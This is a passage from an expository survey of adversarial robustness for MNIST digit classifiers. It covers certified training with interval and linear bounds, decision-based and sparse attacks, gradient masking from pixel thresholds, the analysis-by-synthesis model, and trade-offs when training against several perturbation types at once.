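Interval bounds are nevertheless useful in training, because computing them takes only about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network, and the network can adapt to them. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a four-layer MNIST network with interval bounds and certified 89.3% of the test digits at ε = 0.3 with the same bounds. Two other proof methods that are normally much tighter certified only 34.7% and 2.2% of the digits on that network. Certified accuracy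 therefore depends on both the network and the verifier, and a low value may only mean that the verifier doesn't suit the network.

Another way to keep intervals narrow is to change the units. An ordinary unit adds up its inputs, so many small changes can combine into a large one. In *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Agrawal, de Alfaro and Helmbold (2019) built units whose output depends only on the input with the largest weighted distance from a learned value. For a network of these units trained only on unaltered digits, interval bounds certified more than 83% of the test set at ε = 0.2. Ordinary ReLU networks have since done better with certified training, and one by Zhang and colleagues reached 95.87% at the same ε.

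### Linear bounds and the 87% certificate at ε = 0.4

Interval training is unstable at the start, when the bounds are so loose that the loss gives little guidance. Researchers usually stabilize it by raising ε gradually from zero and mixing in some ordinary loss. Zhang and colleagues added tighter bounds that account for how each unit depends on the pixels.

Their method, CROWN-IBP, replaces every unstable ReLU with two straight lines, one below it and one above. For an input z between l and u, with α any number from 0 to 1,

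$$\alpha z\ \le\ \mathrm{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

For z₂ in the two-pixel network, the upper line is 0.5z₂ + 0.15. The second unit counts negatively in the margin, so a lower bound on the margin uses this upper line:

$$m\ \ge\ z_1-2(0.5z_2+0.15)=0.7-2x_2$$

Pixel x₁ has cancelled out. The interval method could not cancel it because it kept only the two ranges, not how they depended on the pixels. The bound is lowest at x₂ = 0.3, where it equals 0.1. This is the exact minimum here, but in larger networks the lines usually give a bound somewhat below the true minimum.

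Using linear bounds for every layer can make training hundreds of times slower. CROWN-IBP avoids most of this slowdown by using interval bounds for the hidden layers and linear bounds only for the margins, of which MNIST has few. On MNIST, training shifts gradually from the linear bounds to pure interval bounds as ε grows. The linear bounds stabilize early training, and the shift to interval bounds makes the finished network well suited to interval verification.

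The best network at ε = 0.4 classified 97.83% of the unaltered digits correctly. Its accuracy was 90.53% under PGD with 200 steps, and its certified accuracy was 87.94%, with slightly lower values for other training settings. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, later reported a certified accuracy of 87% for a network from this work. For at least 87% of the test digits, then, the prediction is correct and no attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.4 can alter it.

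The MIT network loses most of its accuracy well below that budget. At 0.3, the budget used in its training, AutoAttack had already reduced its accuracy to 88.50%, so its robust accuracy is at most that. Zhang and colleagues certified 92.98% for their network at the same budget, so their network is more robust on the test set, and no stronger attack can change that ranking.

### The best certified scores

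Results published before 2024 are hard to compare because research groups used different verifiers and put different amounts of effort into tuning. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main methods with one architecture, one verifier and similar tuning. Their best MNIST results came from TAPS, which uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest. Interval bounds overestimate the worst-case loss and PGD underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. The training loss is therefore not a guaranteed bound, but this doesn't weaken the certificates, because a separate exact verifier produces them after training.

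| Training | Budget | Unaltered digits | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% | none of 10 digits |
| TAPS | 0.1 | 99.16% | 98.58% | 98.52% |
| PGD | 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | none of 10 digits |
| Interval bounds | 0.3 | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% |
| TAPS | 0.3 | 98.56% | 94.66% | 93.95% |

The attack was AutoAttack for the PGD-trained networks, and PGD combined with the verifier's own search for the others. For the TAPS network at 0.1, attacks and proofs left only six test digits undecided. At 0.3, the network misclassified 144 digits without any attack and another 390 under attack, and 71 were undecided. For each of these 71, either the attacks missed an adversarial example, or the network is robust but the verifier could not finish the proof within 1,000 seconds.

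For the PGD-trained networks, the gap is almost no evidence about robustness. Mao and colleagues tried to certify only the first ten test digits, ran out of time on each, and recorded the certified accuracy as roughly zero. Even if the verifier could certify a quarter of all the digits, it would fail on ten in a row about once in 18 tries. More importantly, a timeout is not an error by the network. Current verifiers cannot determine whether its robust accuracy at 0.3 is close to 93.83% or well below it.

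In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues retuned four certified training methods with an automated search. Plain interval training reached the highest certified accuracy at 0.3, 94.00%, with 98.52% accuracy on unaltered digits. The newer methods scored within a point of that certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as noise, and conclude that training based on interval bounds has probably reached its limit on this benchmark. Certified accuracy at 0.3 has risen by only about one point since CROWN-IBP in 2019.

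The digits that remain uncertified are largely the same for every method. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks at 0.3 and found 452 test digits that the verifier could not certify for any of them. If the networks had failed independently, the expected number would have been zero. Some digits may be hard for any network of this kind to classify robustly, and a few may be ambiguous even without an attack.

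### What a certificate leaves open

Certificates for the test digits do not cover new handwriting, or large changes under another distance measure. Mao and colleagues cover only ℓ∞ because, they say, no exact, non-random certified training method scales to the other distances.

Certification also assumes that the original label stays correct everywhere in the allowed region. At ε = 0.4, an attacker can raise the background to 0.4 and lower the ink to 0.6, which leaves a contrast of 0.2, and can also redraw parts of the digit. Tramèr and colleagues made altered digits within this budget that people read as a different digit. If the original digit was certified at this ε, the network is guaranteed to give the altered image the original label, which is now wrong.

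## The same network tested under other distance measures

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network only against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, but they also attacked it with changes measured in ℓ2. They reported "quite good accuracy" even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, which they noted is large enough to confuse a person. Training against ℓ∞ changes had given the network much less ℓ2 robustness than this result suggested. PGD was the only attack they used for this test, and later attacks fooled the network on most digits with ℓ2 changes of less than 1.5.

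The network's training doesn't cover some of these changes. Flipping two pixels completely gives an ℓ2 distance of √2, or about 1.41, and an ℓ∞ distance of 1, more than three times the trained limit of 0.3. An attacker who stays within that limit has to spread the same ℓ2 distance over at least 23 pixels.

### Sparse changes and the ℓ1 attack

The first evidence against the ℓ2 claim came within months. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, used an attack called EAD, which looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

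$$c\,f(x')+\beta\lVert x'-x\rVert_1+\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2$$

The first term falls as a wrong label's score rises above the others, and stops falling once that score leads by a chosen margin κ. With β = 0, this is the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack. The ℓ1 term makes the change sparse because it penalizes tiny changes that the squared term barely penalizes. Changing a pixel by 0.001 adds 0.000001 to the squared term, but ten times as much to the ℓ1 term at β = 0.01, the value Sharma and Chen settled on.

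They computed the altered digits on three undefended networks with the MIT architecture, then fed them to the MIT network. The table shows how often the MIT network gave any wrong label, over 1,000 test digits. Distances are averaged over the successful examples.

| Attack | MIT network fooled | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 10 | 4.9% | 23.2 | 1.70 | 0.42 |
| Carlini–Wagner, κ = 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.70 | 0.76 |
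| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| PGD, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |

EAD with κ = 30 fooled the network on 94.5% of digits at an average ℓ2 distance of 4.19. That result is hard to reconcile with good accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 4.5, especially since the attack never used the MIT network's gradients.

Sharma and Chen concluded instead that ℓ∞ is a poor measure of how much an image has visibly changed, because their sparse examples look much cleaner than PGD images with the same ℓ∞ distance. The point is fair, but the comparison favours EAD, since PGD at ε = 0.8 can turn any digit into plain grey. An ℓ1 distance of 34 is also not small, as it is equivalent to completely flipping 34 pixels. Sharma and Chen judged the visual effect by eye from sample images. They called the challenge's ℓ∞ rule unrealistic, but images with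 an ℓ∞ distance near 1 are not evidence of the network's accuracy within 0.3.

### Attacks that use only the predicted label

Transferred attacks usually change an image more than necessary. Schott and colleagues wanted to find the smallest changes that fool the MIT network itself, so they ran gradient attacks, transferred attacks and several decision-based attacks, two of which mattered most.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack. Most attacks start at the original image and move away until the label changes. This one starts far away, at an image that already has a wrong label, and works its way back:

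1. Fill an image with random pixel values, and draw again if the network happens to give it the original digit's label. (For a targeted attack, start from a real image of the target class.)
2. Take a small random step sideways, so that the new image is as far from the original digit as the old one.
3. Ask the network for a label. If it is still wrong, take a small step towards the original digit and ask again.
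4. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong. Otherwise go back to the previous image.
5. Repeat until the steps towards the original have shrunk to almost nothing.

If the current image is at an ℓ2 distance of 3.0 from the original, a sideways step might be a tenth of that, or 0.3, and the inward step a hundredth, which would bring the distance to 2.97. The attack adjusts both fractions as it runs. Close to a flat decision boundary, a random sideways step should land on either side about equally often. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps leave the image misclassified, the boundary bends too much at that scale, and the attack shortens them. If half or more do, the attack lengthens them. It adjusts the inward step by its success rate in the same way.

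Because the Boundary Attack uses so little information, it needs many queries. On a network for photographs, it needed about 1.2 million predictions per image, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed 16,000 predictions and as many gradients. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) notes that such random walks are not guaranteed to converge. It also describes a successor, Boundary Attack++, which estimates the gradient's direction from labels alone and needs far fewer queries.

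On an undefended MNIST network, the results in Brendel and colleagues' paper convert to a median ℓ2 distance of about 1.7 for the Boundary Attack, compared with 1.3 for Carlini–Wagner. The Boundary Attack is therefore somewhat worse when gradients are good, but it has an advantage when they are poor. On a network with defensive distillation, FGSM failed altogether, while the Boundary Attack's median distance rose only to about 1.8.

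Schott and colleagues added the Pointwise Attack, which tries to change as few pixels as possible. It first sets random pixels to black or white, adding more until the network gives a wrong label. It then goes through the changed pixels one at a time, restoring each to its original value if the label stays wrong. It repeats these passes, because a pixel that was necessary earlier may have become unnecessary, and stops when it cannot restore any remaining pixel. A different set of pixels might cause a wrong label with fewer changes, so Schott and colleagues ran the attack ten times per digit.

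### Four pixels are enough

For each test digit, Schott and colleagues recorded the size of the smallest change with which any attack succeeded. They assigned a distance of zero to digits the network already misclassified and infinity to digits no attack could break. The median of these distances is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%. They also reported accuracy at fixed budgets of 1.5 in ℓ2 and 12 pixels in ℓ0.

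| Classifier | ℓ2 median | Accuracy at ℓ2 1.5 | ℓ0 median | Accuracy at 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 1.1 | 8% | 9 | 19% |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.5 | 53% | 10 | 34% |
| MIT network | 1.4 | 35% | 4 | 0% |

PGD training made the network slightly more robust in ℓ2. Schott and colleagues say the changes that fooled it were no larger than those that fooled undefended networks, which is slightly too harsh given that its accuracy under attack was 35%, compared with 8% for an undefended network. But a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training digit, did at least as well with no defence.

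In ℓ0, the MIT network was less robust than an undefended network. Changing four of the 784 pixels was enough to make it misclassify half of the digits, and changing 12 was enough for practically all of them. The thresholds in the first layer are a plausible reason. No blank pixel rose above 0.3 during training, so the network was never trained to limit its response to a larger change. A stray white pixel passes every threshold at full strength, and the later layers may treat it as part of a stroke. Schott and colleagues did not test this explanation.

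Schott and colleagues say that the MIT network "overfits" to ℓ∞, which Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, consider somewhat unfair. The network resists the attacks it was trained against, which was the goal. This is a good defence of the training method, but it doesn't support the claim about ℓ2 budgets of 4.5, which concerned changes outside the training set-up.

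The results of the separate ℓ2 attacks show where that claim came from. Each number below is the median distance an attack needed.

| ℓ2 attack | Ordinary network | MIT network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| DeepFool (treats decision boundaries as flat) | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| PGD with numerically estimated gradients | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Transferred from another network | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Pointwise Attack | 3.4 | 1.9 |
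| Boundary Attack | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Schott and colleagues reproduced the original result with PGD, which needed a median distance of 4.8 on the MIT network. They read a similar median, above 5, from the MIT group's own plot. Under the Boundary Attack, adversarial training gives the network almost no advantage in ℓ2, although anyone who ran only gradient attacks would have concluded that it made the network about four times as robust.

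### Why gradient attacks saw a flat loss

Tramèr and Boneh traced the failure of the gradient attacks to the pixel thresholds. In the network whose weights the MIT group had first kept secret, the three active filters compute approximately the following outputs for a pixel with value x:

| Pixel value x | ReLU(0.6(x − 0.3)) | ReLU(1.34(x − 0.3)) | ReLU(0.86(x − 0.7)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
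| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.26 |

For pixel values between 0 and 0.3, all three outputs stay at zero, so their slope is zero too. The other 29 filters respond in that range, but their weights are tiny. Most of an MNIST image is blank background, and at those pixels the gradient gives an attacker almost no information. The attacker can't tell from it that raising a pixel to 1 would have a large effect, or which of several hundred blank pixels would harm the classification most.

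An ℓ2 attack is allowed to raise a few pixels to the cut-off at 0.3, but ℓ2 PGD divides each step among the pixels in proportion to their gradients, so it changes other pixels instead. Random restarts hardly help, because a random change with an ℓ2 size of 2, spread over 784 pixels, moves a typical pixel by only 0.07. Estimating gradients numerically also fails to find these changes, since a small trial change to a blank pixel leaves the loss the same. Brendel and colleagues had already warned that robust training can create a flat plateau with sharp edges around an image, which defeats attacks that use either estimated or exact gradients.

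Both decision-based attacks start with pixels already past the cut-offs. The Boundary Attack's first image has random values across the whole range, and the Pointwise Attack begins with pixels at full black or white. The attacks then only need to find which of these changes they can undo. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around sample digits along two directions, one found by PGD and the other by a decision-based attack. The directions were at right angles, and the loss rose in abrupt steps.

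This account also explains why PGD works much better on the same network under the ℓ∞ budget. Hardly any of the threshold units can switch on or off within that budget, so the loss is fairly flat but smooth, and PGD can follow its slope. Tramèr and Boneh object to an earlier explanation, that adversarial training makes all gradients small, because it would not explain why gradient attacks do well in ℓ∞. Their own account needs a small qualification, because the grey edges of strokes can still cross a cut-off within the ℓ∞ budget, as Square Attack's later success suggests.

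To check the effect, they trained their own copies of the MIT architecture and attacked them on 1,000 test digits with an ℓ2 budget of 2. They ran PGD with 100 steps and 40 restarts.

| ℓ2 attack, budget 2 | Ordinary training | Trained on ℓ∞ attacks | Trained on ℓ2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.0% | 78.1% | 74.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 10.4% | 78.4% | 74.5% |
| Boundary Attack | 31.0% | 14.0% | 81.7% |
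| All three combined | 8.5% | 11.3% | 71.8% |

Under PGD alone, the ℓ∞-trained network looks slightly more robust to ℓ2 changes than the network trained on them, but under all three attacks it is barely better than an ordinary network. That 2.8-point difference is small for a sample of 1,000. The pattern was the same in ℓ1. At a budget of 10, the ℓ∞-trained network kept 66.9% accuracy against a gradient attack designed for ℓ1, but only 15.0% against the Pointwise Attack.

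The comparison between the two adversarially trained networks exposes a weakness in PGD training. Training against ℓ2 PGD is meant to produce a low loss under that attack, but the ℓ∞-trained network has a lower loss under it than the ℓ2-trained network does. If the ℓ2 training had found the same thresholds, its objective would have favoured them, although they offer almost no protection. Instead, it reached a solution that is far more robust in practice despite its higher loss. Tramèr and Boneh find this surprising, and nothing guarantees that it will happen in other cases.

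Decision-based attacks can't replace gradient attacks either. Under the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, Boundary Attack++ left the ℓ∞-trained network at 98.5% accuracy, while PGD reduced it to 91.1%. On the ordinary network, the Boundary Attack missed many ℓ2 errors that PGD found. A robustness test needs both kinds of attack because either can fail without any sign.

### Analysis by synthesis

Schott and colleagues also proposed a classifier that uses no adversarial training, the analysis-by-synthesis model (ABS). It redraws the image as each of the ten digits and picks the digit whose version best matches the image, rather than looking for features that separate the digits.

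ABS has ten separate variational autoencoders. Each is a pair of networks that learns from the training images of a single digit. An encoder compresses an image into eight numbers, and a decoder turns eight numbers back into an image. The decoder for 3s can draw many different 3s, but should be unable to draw a convincing 8. Let G_c(z) be the image that the decoder for digit c draws from the eight numbers z. The score for digit c is, up to a constant,

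$$s_c(x)=\max_z\Big[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert G_c(z)-x\rVert_2^2-K(z)\Big]$$

The first term penalises differences between the drawing and the image x, and σ sets the strength of this penalty. K(z) penalises unusual values of z, which correspond to odd ways of writing the digit.

After training, the model searches for the best z directly instead of using the encoders, because an encoder is a neural network that an attacker could fool. For each digit, it tries 8,000 random values of z and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. Labelling one image therefore takes comparisons with 80,000 drawings and 500 gradient steps, while an ordinary network needs one forward pass.

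The reason to expect robustness is that a small ℓ2 change to the image can only slightly change its distance from any drawing. Ignore K(z) for a moment. Let a be the distance from the image to the best drawing of the correct digit, and d the distance to the nearest drawing of any other digit. A change of ℓ2 size r can raise the first distance to at most a + r and lower the second to at least d − r. The prediction is therefore safe as long as

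$$r<\frac{d-a}{2}$$

If the best drawing of a 3 is 3.0 away from the image and the nearest drawing of another digit is 5.0 away, no ℓ2 change smaller than 1.0 can alter the answer. With K(z) included, Schott and colleagues calculated an average safe distance of 0.690 over the test set. The best earlier guarantee they cite was 0.48, for a network with similar accuracy on unaltered digits.

The bound is not a strict certificate because it assumes that the search has found the nearest drawing of every wrong digit. If the search missed a closer one, d and the guarantee are both too large. Schott and colleagues argue that their estimates are very tight because z has only eight dimensions and the search also samples it by brute force.

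Binary ABS is a version of ABS that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Both models classified 99.0% of unaltered digits correctly. The table gives the median distance for each model, followed by its accuracy at the fixed budget.

| Classifier | ℓ2 (budget 1.5) | ℓ∞ (budget 0.3) | ℓ0 (budget 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT network | 1.4, 35% | 0.34, 88% | 4, 0% |
| ABS | 2.3, 80% | 0.23, 8% | 22, 78% |
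| Binary ABS | 1.3, 39% | 0.44, 77% | 36, 82% |

ABS is the most robust in ℓ2 by a wide margin, as expected of a model that compares images by ℓ2 distance. The same design explains its drop to 8% accuracy in ℓ∞, because an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows ℓ2 distances of up to 8.4, far more than the model can withstand.

Binarization fixes this by removing most of the small changes, but the model loses its lead in ℓ2. The model now treats a blank pixel as full ink once it rises to 0.5, and a grey pixel at 0.4 has to rise by only 0.1, so each flip adds less to the ℓ2 distance. Binary ABS loses nothing in ℓ0, which counts every changed pixel equally, however small the change. Neither version is strong in all three distances, and the best figures come from two different models.

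Schott and colleagues also saw that the ℓ2 examples that fooled ABS often looked like something between two digits, while the changes that fooled the MIT network were visible but made little sense to a person. In another test, they started from noise and adjusted it until a classifier was at least 90% confident that it showed a 1. The ordinary and MIT networks both reached that confidence on unrecognisable images, but ABS did not. This was partly because of ABS's final step, which Schott and colleagues designed to spread the probability evenly over the digits when none of the drawings fits.

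The robustness figures for ABS are upper bounds, less reliable than those for the MIT network. The model's search step prevents attackers from computing ordinary gradients, which Schott and colleagues acknowledge may give it an unfair advantage. They compensated with estimated gradients, decision-based attacks and a custom attack that repeatedly moves the image 1% of the way towards the best drawing of the most likely wrong digit. The custom attack needed a median ℓ2 distance of 2.7, more than DeepFool with estimated gradients (2.4) or the Boundary Attack (2.6), although an attack built for the model should probably need a smaller distance than they do.

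They planned to release the weights so that others could try. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* reused their scores as upper bounds for comparison without attacking the models again. The 88.50% for the MIT network, by contrast, comes after a public challenge and several independent rounds of attacks.

The approach also scales poorly. It needs a separate autoencoder and search for every class, and a first attempt on CIFAR-10 reached only 54% accuracy on unaltered photographs, compared with about 95% for ordinary networks.

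### How the choice of ε changes the ranking

At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the MIT network is more accurate than Binary ABS, at 88% to 77%. At 0.35, Binary ABS is more accurate. The medians establish this, because the MIT network's accuracy falls to 50% at 0.34, while that of Binary ABS doesn't fall to 50% until 0.44. The two accuracy curves must cross between 0.30 and 0.34.

Neither budget is obviously the right test. Schott and colleagues call the MIT network's lead at 0.3, its training budget, an artefact of the threshold. That goes a little too far, since 0.3 was the budget announced in advance and the network resists most changes within it. But that lead is no reason to prefer the network for an application where nobody has fixed the budget at 0.3.

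Reporting a median removes the need to choose a budget, but it leaves out other differences between classifiers. The MIT network and the nearest-neighbour classifier have almost the same ℓ2 median, at 1.4 and 1.5, yet their accuracies at a budget of 1.5 are 35% and 53%. Someone who needs a classifier to work on nine digits out of ten will care about the smallest successful changes. The median doesn't describe those, but Schott and colleagues also plotted full accuracy curves, which show them.

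Training at a larger budget might avoid the problem, but the training itself can fail. Sharma and Chen retrained the MIT architecture with PGD at different values of ε, and accuracy under attack was 91.14% at 0.3 but 11.35% at 0.4. At 0.4, accuracy on unaltered digits was also 11.35%, which is the share of 1s in the test set, so the network was evidently labelling everything "1". Sharma and Chen attributed this to the size of the distortion. But Zhang and colleagues, who raised ε gradually during training, later certified 87.94% of the test digits at 0.4, so the budget itself was not the obstacle. Sharma and Chen mention no such warm-up.

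## Training one network against several kinds of perturbation

The MIT network misclassified most digits under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which it had not been trained on. The obvious fix is to train on those attacks too. Tramèr and Boneh tried this with the MIT architecture, allowing ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, ℓ1 changes of up to 10 and ℓ2 changes of up to 2.

The goal is high union accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly when the attacker may pick any one of the three kinds of perturbation for each image. If a network has accuracy a under one attack and b under another, its union accuracy against both ranges from a + b − 1, when no image fails under both, to the smaller of a and b, when the failures overlap as much as possible.

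Combining a trained network that resists ℓ∞ changes with one that resists ℓ1 changes doesn't solve the problem. The two will often classify an attacked image differently, so the combined system needs a rule for choosing between their outputs, and the attacker can target that rule too. Tramèr and Boneh point out that the combined system may resist neither kind of change.

### Two training schemes and a sparse attack

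Tramèr and Boneh's two schemes both attack every training image three times, once for each distance. The "max" scheme then trains only on the altered image with the highest loss, and the "avg" scheme trains on all three. If A₁ to Aₙ are the attacks, the loss on an image x with label y is

$$L_{\max}=\max_k L(\theta,A_k(x),y),\qquad L_{\mathrm{avg}}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}L(\theta,A_k(x),y)$$

If the attacks reach losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, the max loss is 2.0 and the avg loss is 0.9. The max scheme matches union accuracy more closely, but it relies on every attack being strong. If the ℓ1 attack is weak, it will seldom produce the highest loss, and the network will rarely train on ℓ1 perturbations even when damaging ones exist. Both schemes take about three times as long as training against one attack.

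For a given ℓ1 distance, changing only the pixel with the largest gradient raises the loss fastest. PGD in ℓ1 would therefore change one pixel per step, which is too slow for training. Tramèr and Boneh's replacement, Sparse ℓ1 Descent (SLIDE), divides each step equally among the pixels with the largest gradients. With a step of 0.8 shared among eight pixels, each would change by 0.1. SLIDE skips pixels that cannot move in the desired direction, such as a pixel already at zero that would have to go lower to raise the loss. When the total change exceeds the ℓ1 limit, the projection shrinks each pixel's change by the same amount, stopping at zero, so the smallest changes disappear and the perturbation stays sparse.

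SLIDE did about as well as EAD, the slower ℓ1 attack that Sharma and Chen had used. SLIDE reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 13.0%, compared with 18.8% under EAD, but EAD did slightly better against the jointly trained networks.

### About 50% against all three distances

The scores below combine several attacks per distance, including decision-based ones, on 1,000 test digits.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ1, 10 | ℓ2, 2 | Union |
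|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 only | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 only | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three, avg | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| All three, max | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Each network trained on one attack resists that attack fairly well. Training against ℓ1 attacks also gives a good deal of ℓ2 robustness, and vice versa, but neither gives any ℓ∞ robustness. If one network could match the best score in every column, and its failures overlapped completely, its union accuracy would be 71.8%. The better of the two jointly trained networks scores 19 points lower.

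The joint networks' failures overlap heavily across attack types. The max network scores 56.0% under ℓ2 attacks alone and 52.4% against the union, so adding attacks under the other two distances lowers its accuracy by only 3.6 points. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some digits are easier to classify robustly, regardless of the type of perturbation.

Part of the shortfall comes from gradient masking. The joint networks learned the same pixel thresholds as the MIT network, which leave ℓ1 and ℓ2 gradient attacks with gradients close to zero. The max network scored 75.7% under ℓ2 PGD, slightly better than the 74.7% of the network trained only on ℓ2 attacks. Under the Boundary Attack, the max network scored 59.7%, while the ℓ2-trained network scored 81.7%. Joint training had therefore made adversarial examples harder for PGD to find without removing them.

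This result weakens the case for PGD training more than the MIT network's ℓ2 failure did, because the joint networks were trained on ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and still learned to make those attacks miss existing adversarial examples. Tramèr and Boneh argue that the finding makes MNIST worth keeping as a benchmark. Thresholding makes ℓ∞ robustness easy, but it hinders a network that must also resist perturbations measured by other distances.

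### Noise combined with rotation

Tramèr and Boneh also paired ℓ∞ noise with rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to three pixels. A network trained only on noise had 91.4% accuracy under noise, and one trained only on rotations and shifts had 94.6% under those, but each had almost no accuracy when the attacker could choose either kind of perturbation for each image. A network trained with the max scheme had 89.6% accuracy under noise, 85.6% under rotations and shifts, and 83.8% when the attacker could choose either.

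That is less than eight points below the 91.4% that a network with no trade-off could reach. Masking may have done less harm here because the rotation attack doesn't use gradients. Training used the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, and testing covered every combination on a grid.

An attacker who can use either kind of change might also combine them. Tramèr and Boneh gave the attacker a fraction β of the rotation budget and 1 − β of the noise budget. With β = 0.5, for example, the attacker can turn a digit by up to 15°, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels and then change each pixel by up to 0.15. The attack tried random rotations and shifts, added noise to each, and kept the result that was worst for the network. The max network's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

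Such blends need not help when both parts are ordinary pixel changes. For a linear classifier with weights w, a blend of changes r₁ and r₂ shifts the score by

$$w\cdot\big(\beta r_1+(1-\beta)r_2\big)=\beta\,(w\cdot r_1)+(1-\beta)(w\cdot r_2)$$

This is a weighted average of the two separate shifts, so it can't exceed the larger one. Rotations and translations don't scale this way. Moving a digit by one pixel may do nearly as much damage as moving it by three, which leaves most of the budget for noise. Tramèr and Boneh prove that the blend is strictly stronger even for some linear classifiers. They didn't test blends of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes on MNIST, because gradient masking would have made the results hard to interpret.

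The 21-point drop shows that robustness to each kind of change separately doesn't carry over to mixtures. The network never trained on mixtures, so adversarial training might still make a network robust to them.

### Why resisting one distance can rule out another

Masking is a failure of the training method, and a better attack might fix it. Tramèr and Boneh also asked whether some conflict would remain with perfect training. They studied an artificial problem with two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1, one strong feature and d weak ones:

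$$x_0=\begin{cases}y&\text{with probability }p_0\\-y&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

The strong feature x₀ usually equals the label. Each weak feature follows a bell curve centred a very small distance η to the label's side of zero, and α controls the size of η. One weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of the weak features can be very informative. With α = 2 and d = 784, η is about 0.07. For an example labelled +1, the sum averages 56 with a standard deviation of 28, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time.

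Suppose an ℓ∞ attacker may change each feature by up to 2η, or about 0.14. This lowers the strong feature, x₀, only from 1 to 0.86. But the attacker can lower all 784 weak features at once, which moves the average of their sum from 56 to −56. The weak features then indicate the wrong label, so a classifier that resists this attack has to rely on x₀.

Now suppose an ℓ1 attacker has a total budget of 2. The attacker can change the strong feature, x₀, from +1 to −1, but can reduce the sum of the weak features from 56 to 54 at most. A classifier that resists this attack has to rely on the weak features and mostly ignore x₀, which is the opposite of what the ℓ∞ attack requires.

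A cleverer classifier that uses both kinds of feature can't escape the conflict. Take an example labelled +1 and let the ℓ∞ attacker reverse its weak features. The strong feature now looks like that of a +1 example and the weak features like those of a −1 example. Next, take an example labelled −1 and let the ℓ1 attacker flip its strong feature. The result has exactly the same distribution, but the correct label is now −1. Whatever the classifier answers, being right in one case means being wrong in the other, so its accuracies under these two attacks add up to exactly 1. Other attacks within the budgets may do more damage, which gives the theorem:

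$$\tfrac12\big(R_\infty+R_1\big)\ \ge\ \tfrac12$$

Here R∞ and R₁ are the classifier's error rates under the worst allowed ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes. A classifier that always answers +1 also has an average error of one half, so no classifier can do better than one that ignores its input. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations.

The theorem holds for every classifier, however much data and computing power go into training it, so robustness to two distances can conflict for reasons unrelated to PGD or neural networks. But the result depends on the budgets. In a variant with α = 2, Tramèr and Boneh lower the ℓ∞ budget from 2η to 1.5η and raise the ℓ1 budget to 3. A nonlinear classifier can then achieve at most 35% error against the union. A blended attack still defeats every classifier in that variant. It uses two-thirds of the ℓ∞ budget to centre the weak features on zero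 and a third of the ℓ1 budget to set x₀ to zero. Together, these changes erase all information about the label.

Digits also differ from the model, which has a single strong feature that an ℓ1 attacker can flip. A handwritten digit has dozens of inked pixels. An ℓ∞ change of 0.3 cannot erase any of them, and an ℓ1 budget of 10 can flip only ten of them completely. It is not obvious why a classifier that relies on the whole stroke would have to fail under one of the two attacks.

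The max network scored 52.4% on MNIST against all three distances, compared with 10% for random guessing. Theory and experiment differ more clearly for rotations and shifts. In a second theorem of the same kind, with shifts of up to three pixels, any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%, although separate classifiers can each stay below 10%. On real digits, the max network's average error under noise and rotation was 12.4%, compared with 7.0% for the two specialised networks. Tramèr and Boneh warn that results on such simple distributions may not show what is inevitable in practice. The theorems make a trade-off on MNIST plausible but don't establish how large it must be.

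### Choosing the steepest distance at every step

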